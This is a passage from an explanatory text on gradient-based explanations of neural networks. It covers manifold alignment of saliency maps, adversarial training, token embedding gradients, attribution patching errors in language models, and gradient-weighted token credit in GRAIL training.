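Real data only approximate this case. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variation and the other 631 account for the remaining 5%, so training has some influence in those directions too. Random leftovers may explain some of the noise in saliency maps, but Shah and colleagues ruled them out as the cause of feature leakage on BlockMNIST.

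### Gradients along and across the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a gradient lies along the data. Nobody knows the exact surface on which real images lie, so they trained a generative network on MNIST and used it to generate new digits, each from ten numbers. These images have 1,024 pixels each but lie on a known ten-dimensional surface. The researchers projected each gradient onto the directions along the surface and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient.

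| Map | Average fraction along the surface |
|---|---|
| Random vector | about 0.1 |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, ordinary training | 0.40 |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

A fraction of 0.31 means that about a tenth (0.31²) of the gradient's squared length lies along the data. The fraction rose quickly at the start of ordinary training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high fraction. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem with a classifier that makes no errors, yet has gradients entirely along the data for nearly half the inputs and entirely perpendicular to it for nearly half.

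Their hypothesis is that maps are more structured and explanatory the more they lie along the data surface. In a user study, people compared the two parts of the same map and called the part along the surface more structured in 580 of 600 trials, and never the other part. On CIFAR-10, they thought gradient times input highlighted the object better in 217 of 300 trials, and the gradient in 36. But nobody had told them about the classifier, so they were judging how the maps looked, not whether the maps explained its decisions.

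Bordt and colleagues consider it necessary for an explanation to lie along the data, but not sufficient, since a random direction along the data's surface looks structured and has nothing to do with the network. They would not call the part of the gradient that points across the data an explanation, even if the network responded strongly to it. That is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know which feature of an X-ray mattered, but an engineer who wants to know whether faint static could change the diagnosis needs the part that points across the data.

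### Why adversarial training makes gradients look like objects

The gradients of adversarially trained networks ranked pixels usefully in Shah and colleagues' tests. They also often resemble the object in the image. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute the resemblance to the networks being much less sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes along it.

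They first prove that, for very small noise, this insensitivity and the alignment of the gradient are the same property. If u is random noise with variance σ² in every direction, the output changes by about ∇f·u, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is only across the data, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's component across the data. Dividing the second average by the first gives the share of the squared gradient that lies across the data. The theorem thus makes the question testable with noise, but it does not explain why robust training favours one part of the gradient.

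Srinivas and colleagues offer an argument for that, based on training with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. The network needs some slope along the data to tell the classes apart, so reducing that part of the gradient lowers accuracy, while reducing the part across the data does not. In the earlier example, a penalty would remove the term 100x₂ at once, because it does not help on any image. They suspect that adversarial training works similarly, but say they have no rigorous proof.

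Their experiments fit the argument well. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using a gradient penalty, added noise or adversarial training, each at various strengths, and estimated the data surface with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive across the data surface than along it. As the strength increased, sensitivity across the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it at first stayed about the same. With very strong training, both sensitivities and accuracy fell. The gradients looked most like natural images at intermediate strengths, according to an automatic measure of their visual similarity to the gradients of an image-generating model.

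A gradient can look natural without marking what matters for the class, because it may follow realistic changes in the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish the signal, the part of the image that is informative about the class, from the distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, lie entirely on the signal. To test whether trained networks come close to this, they added a letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

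The distinction does not always help. A background associated with the class, as water is with boats, is part of the signal, and even an ideal classifier may respond to it. A clear map of an adversarially trained network also does not explain the decisions of an ordinary one, because the two networks have learned to respond to different changes in the image.

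## What a gradient means for a word or token

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unlike a pixel's brightness, the choice of token can't change by a small amount, so the model's output has no derivative with respect to it. Researchers instead differentiate with respect to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

### Tokens as isolated points

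A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. If an embedding has 50 numbers, the gradient for that token also has 50 numbers, one partial derivative for each. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, computed such gradients for a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. He ranked the words in each review by the length of their gradient vectors. Many of the top words were sensible, such as "fantastic" and "horrible". But in one review the top word was "ape", from the phrase "ape was outstanding". The network processed three words at a time, and Hechtlinger thinks "ape" ranked first because "was outstanding" came after it.

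Hechtlinger's network had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, each represented by a separate point in a 50-dimensional space. Almost every point close to "good" represents no word, so a small step almost never leads to another text, whereas some small changes to an image produce another realistic image. The gradient is still exact for very small movements, but the resulting inputs never occur when the network processes text. Anyone who uses the gradient to draw conclusions about real words is extrapolating from one point to another some distance away.

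The extrapolation can work well in simple cases. Hechtlinger trained another network whose input was a list of zeros and ones recording which words a review contained. He computed the derivatives as if these values could vary continuously and averaged them over the test reviews, which gave 0.096 for "excellent" and −0.160 for "worst". He then added up the averages for the words in each review, and the sign of the total matched the network's own prediction for 99.6% of 25,000 reviews. The network was evidently close to linear, so its derivatives predicted the effect of adding or removing a whole word. But its input left out word order, which a language model has to take into account.

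### Length or dot product

To score a token, researchers have to reduce its gradient vector g to one number. The two most common choices are the vector's length (norm), ‖g‖, and its dot product with the token's embedding, g·e.

The norm of the gradient measures sensitivity, because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. Like the absolute values in a saliency map, it has no sign. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient times input, summed over the embedding's entries. It estimates how much the output would fall if the zero vector replaced the embedding, so it is closer to a contribution measured against that baseline.

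The two can disagree completely. Suppose a token has the embedding e = (1, 0) and the gradient g = (0, 4).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | √(0² + 4²) | 4 |
| Dot product with the embedding | 0·1 + 4·0 | 0 |
| Predicted change if a token at (0, 1) replaces it | 0·(−1) + 4·1 | 4 |
| Predicted change if the zero vector replaces it | 0·(−1) + 4·0 | 0 |

The token looks important if we use the gradient's norm, but irrelevant if we use the gradient's dot product with the embedding. The model is sensitive to the second number in the embedding, which is zero for this token. Swapping in a token with a different second number should therefore change the output, while setting the embedding to zero should not. But if every token in the vocabulary had a zero in that place, the norm of 4 would not correspond to any edit a writer could make.

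The norm can also hide large differences between words. Suppose a classifier simply adds up the embeddings in a sentence and multiplies the total by a fixed vector w:

S = w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + w·e_n.

The gradient is w at every position, so the gradients for "outstanding" and "the" have the same norm. Each word adds w·e to the score, where e is the word's embedding. A linear image classifier has a separate weight for each pixel, but here all positions share the same weights, so the norm doesn't depend on which word is where.

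### Predicting a replacement

If a token with embedding e′ replaces one with embedding e, the first-order estimate of the change in the output is

f(e′) − f(e) ≈ g·(e′ − e).

Estimating the effect of replacing a token uses the same approximation as for pixels, applied to a jump between two embeddings. One backward pass gives the gradient g at every position in the text, and multiplying each g by the embedding table gives an estimate for every possible replacement. With a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every single-token replacement would take a million runs of the model, so a practical approach is to run it only on the replacements with the largest estimates.

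The runs are necessary because the same replacement can change the outputs of two models differently even when their gradients are the same. Both f = 4e₂ and f = 4e₁e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the two numbers in the embedding, have an output of 0 and a gradient of (0, 4) at (1, 0). For a move to (0, 1), the estimated change in output is therefore 4 in both cases. The output of 4e₂ does rise to 4, but the output of 4e₁e₂ stays at 0 because the replacement also changes e₁ from 1 to 0.

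Adding a second-order term can correct the estimate. The term is ½ δ·Hδ, where δ = e′ − e and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For 4e₁e₂ it equals −4, which brings the estimate down to the correct value of 0. In a real network, higher-order terms may matter too.

### Linear estimates inside language models

Researchers have tested this kind of estimate extensively on the internal parts of language models. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as one asking for Barcelona's country and one asking for Beijing's. They then copy one internal component's output from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run and record how the answer changes. This requires a separate run for each component. Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating each change as the difference between the component's two outputs multiplied by the gradient. If the component is a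 token's embedding, this is the estimate g·(e′ − e).

Most of these studies concern attention heads, neurons and other internal activations. They show how far linear estimates can go wrong in language models, but they are only indirect evidence about replacing tokens.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tested attribution patching on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most influential components with less compute than any alternative they tried except their own improved version, but it missed some of them. One cause was attention weights on the flat part of their curve. When only one position changes, an attention weight follows a sigmoid curve. Suppose the sigmoid's input falls from 6 to −2. The slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the predicted fall in the attention weight is 0.02. The weight actually falls from 0.998 to 0.119, about 44 times as much.

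The other cause was cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. An estimate of −9.99 for the indirect effect is 11% off, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues dealt with the levelling off by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. To reduce cancellation, they blocked the gradient at one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates.

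The effect of replacing a larger component may be harder to predict, because more changes at once. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used prompts in which a model has to work out who receives an object, and swapped the two people's names. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and the actual effects was almost zero, at 0.006. It rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like Ali and colleagues' method, treat attention weights and normalising factors as constants. These coefficients predicted the effects of this large replacement far better than the gradient did, even though they are less accurate for infinitely small changes.

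Their method also had a particularly large advantage for the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. This result is the most relevant to tokens because the residual stream starts as the token's embedding.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest actual effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of actual effects across 14 combinations of model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its actual effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

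Most of the error came from the network's response after the replaced component rather than the component's nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a neuron's activation function and the curvature that mattered for the output. Adding the second-order term for the whole network reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6% in one case. In another, the replacement was too large for this correction, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing that replacement into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%.

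For factual recall, where the altered prompt contained a random token, even several steps did not help much. The error for one model fell only from 69% to 64%. Averaging the slope at ten points between the two activations gave about the same result. With enough points, that average must equal the actual effect, so either the output changes very unevenly between the activations or something other than curvature adds to the measured error.

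The errors also follow patterns. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's errors tended to recur on other prompts for the same task. Averaging over many prompts therefore doesn't remove them. Measuring the actual effects on a few prompts and using them to correct the averages for other prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79% on a factual task. This suggests that a few such measurements might also reveal a shared error in estimates for token replacements, though the experiments corrected only estimates for internal components.

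### Tests where the answer is known

Early research on text evaluated gradients by looking at examples. In 2016, Li and colleagues used the absolute values of embedding gradients to show which words mattered in networks that classify sentiment. They judged the results only by inspecting a few maps, according to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019).

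Arras and colleagues instead built a task where the correct explanation is known. They trained LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one step at a time while keeping a memory, to add or subtract two numbers. Each step had two slots. The two relevant numbers were in the first slot, and every other step had an irrelevant number in the second. A good explanation should give the relevant steps scores that match their numbers and give all other steps zero.

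The dot product did this almost perfectly. For addition, its correlation with each of the two numbers was above 0.999. For subtraction, the correlations were 0.98 and −0.99, with the correct signs, and the two relevant steps received 98% of the total score. Arras and colleagues left the squared norm out of the results because it performed poorly. This is expected, since a network that adds up the first slots has a slope of 1 for that slot at every step, even where the slot is empty. The squared norm measures sensitivity, so it could hardly pass a test that defines the right answer as what each number added to the output.

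Removing a number did not always identify the relevant steps either. Arras and colleagues set one step at a time to zero in the subtraction task, and the two relevant steps received only 25% of the total score. They suggest that the networks behaved erratically with a number missing because every training example had contained two.

They also removed up to three words from film-review sentences, starting with those that each method scored highest. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and ranking words by their individual removal effects scores 100, the squared norm scored 35, the dot product 66 and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation 97. In another test, they removed the lowest-scoring words first from sentences the network had misclassified, to see whether accuracy improved. The dot product scored 31 and the squared norm −18. Words with a low norm tend to matter little, whereas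 words with a negative dot product can count against the correct class.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues got the opposite result for a transformer. They added examples to three datasets of film reviews and online comments, using invented tokens to determine each added example's label. In the simplest version, one token meant class 0 and another meant class 1. In the second, these tokens counted only if a third token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label.

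Networks trained on this data correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test examples with shortcuts. Networks trained without the shortcuts got 50%, the same as guessing, so the invented tokens must have caused the difference. Bastings and colleagues then checked what fraction of the highest-scoring tokens were the invented ones, counting one or two tokens per text depending on the shortcut. The table averages this fraction over the three datasets.

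| Network and score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| BERT, norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, dot product | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

For the LSTMs, the dot product did better than the norm in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, tied in one and did worse in one. For BERT, an early transformer, the norm was far better in all nine. It also beat every version of integrated gradients tested. Averaging the gradient's signed components worked badly for BERT, with results between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative derivatives cancelled.

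Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that bypass them. That might explain why the gradient's norm works, but not why the dot product of gradient and input fails. The dot product probably fails because BERT normalises each token's vector before the first layer, which brings the dot product close to zero however much the token matters.

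The results for integrated gradients support this explanation. With a zero baseline, it found exactly the same fraction of planted tokens as the dot product in all nine cases. If multiplying all the embeddings by k leaves the output unchanged, then

∇f(kx) = ∇f(x)/k.

The gradients along the line from zero to the input all point in the same direction, so averaging them can't change the ranking. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline improved the results in most cases, which suggests the zero vector was a large part of the problem.

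The norm's success on BERT is good evidence that embedding gradients can identify a token that controls a decision, even though replacing a token changes the embedding by a large amount. But these tokens were easy to identify, since exchanging one for another could reverse the label. The test also scored only the top one or two tokens in texts that always contained a shortcut. Its results don't show that a token with a large norm is evidence for the prediction in an ordinary text.

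### Token scores in the training of language models

Embedding gradients are now also used in training. Developers often improve a language model's mathematical ability by having it write several solutions to a problem, then making the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. A common method, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) gives more credit or blame to tokens with a high gradient score, taking the score as a sign that the token influenced the final answer.

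Their score is the length of the vector that results from multiplying the gradient and the embedding number by number:

s = √[(g₁e₁)² + … + (g_de_d)²],

where g is the gradient of the model's loss on the final answer. This is neither the norm nor the dot product. For e = (1, 1) and g = (3, −3), the dot product is 0 because the products cancel, but s is about 4.2. A high score therefore doesn't mean that removing the token would change the answer much, even to first order.

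The score s also depends on how the embedding space is oriented. In the earlier example, with e = (1, 0) and g = (0, 4), s is 0. If we rotate all the embeddings by 45 degrees and have the next layer undo the rotation, the model's outputs don't change. The gradient's norm is still 4 and its dot product with the embedding is still 0, but s rises to about 2.8.

Training with GRAIL nevertheless raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.6 percentage points over GRPO, across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.0% when Pala and colleagues reweighted only the wrong solutions, but to just 58.2% when they reweighted only the correct ones. They think the score is more useful for finding errors than for finding the decisive steps in a correct solution.

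Better training is only indirect evidence that the score identifies influential tokens, because uneven weights could help for other reasons. Replacing high-scoring tokens and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test. Pala and colleagues also had to override the score for some tokens. The formatting that introduces the final answer can score highly just because it is close to the answer, so they gave it a neutral weight. The answer itself often scored low, but they gave it the maximum weight. They acknowledge that the score is a first-order approximation and misses tokens that matter only in combination with others.
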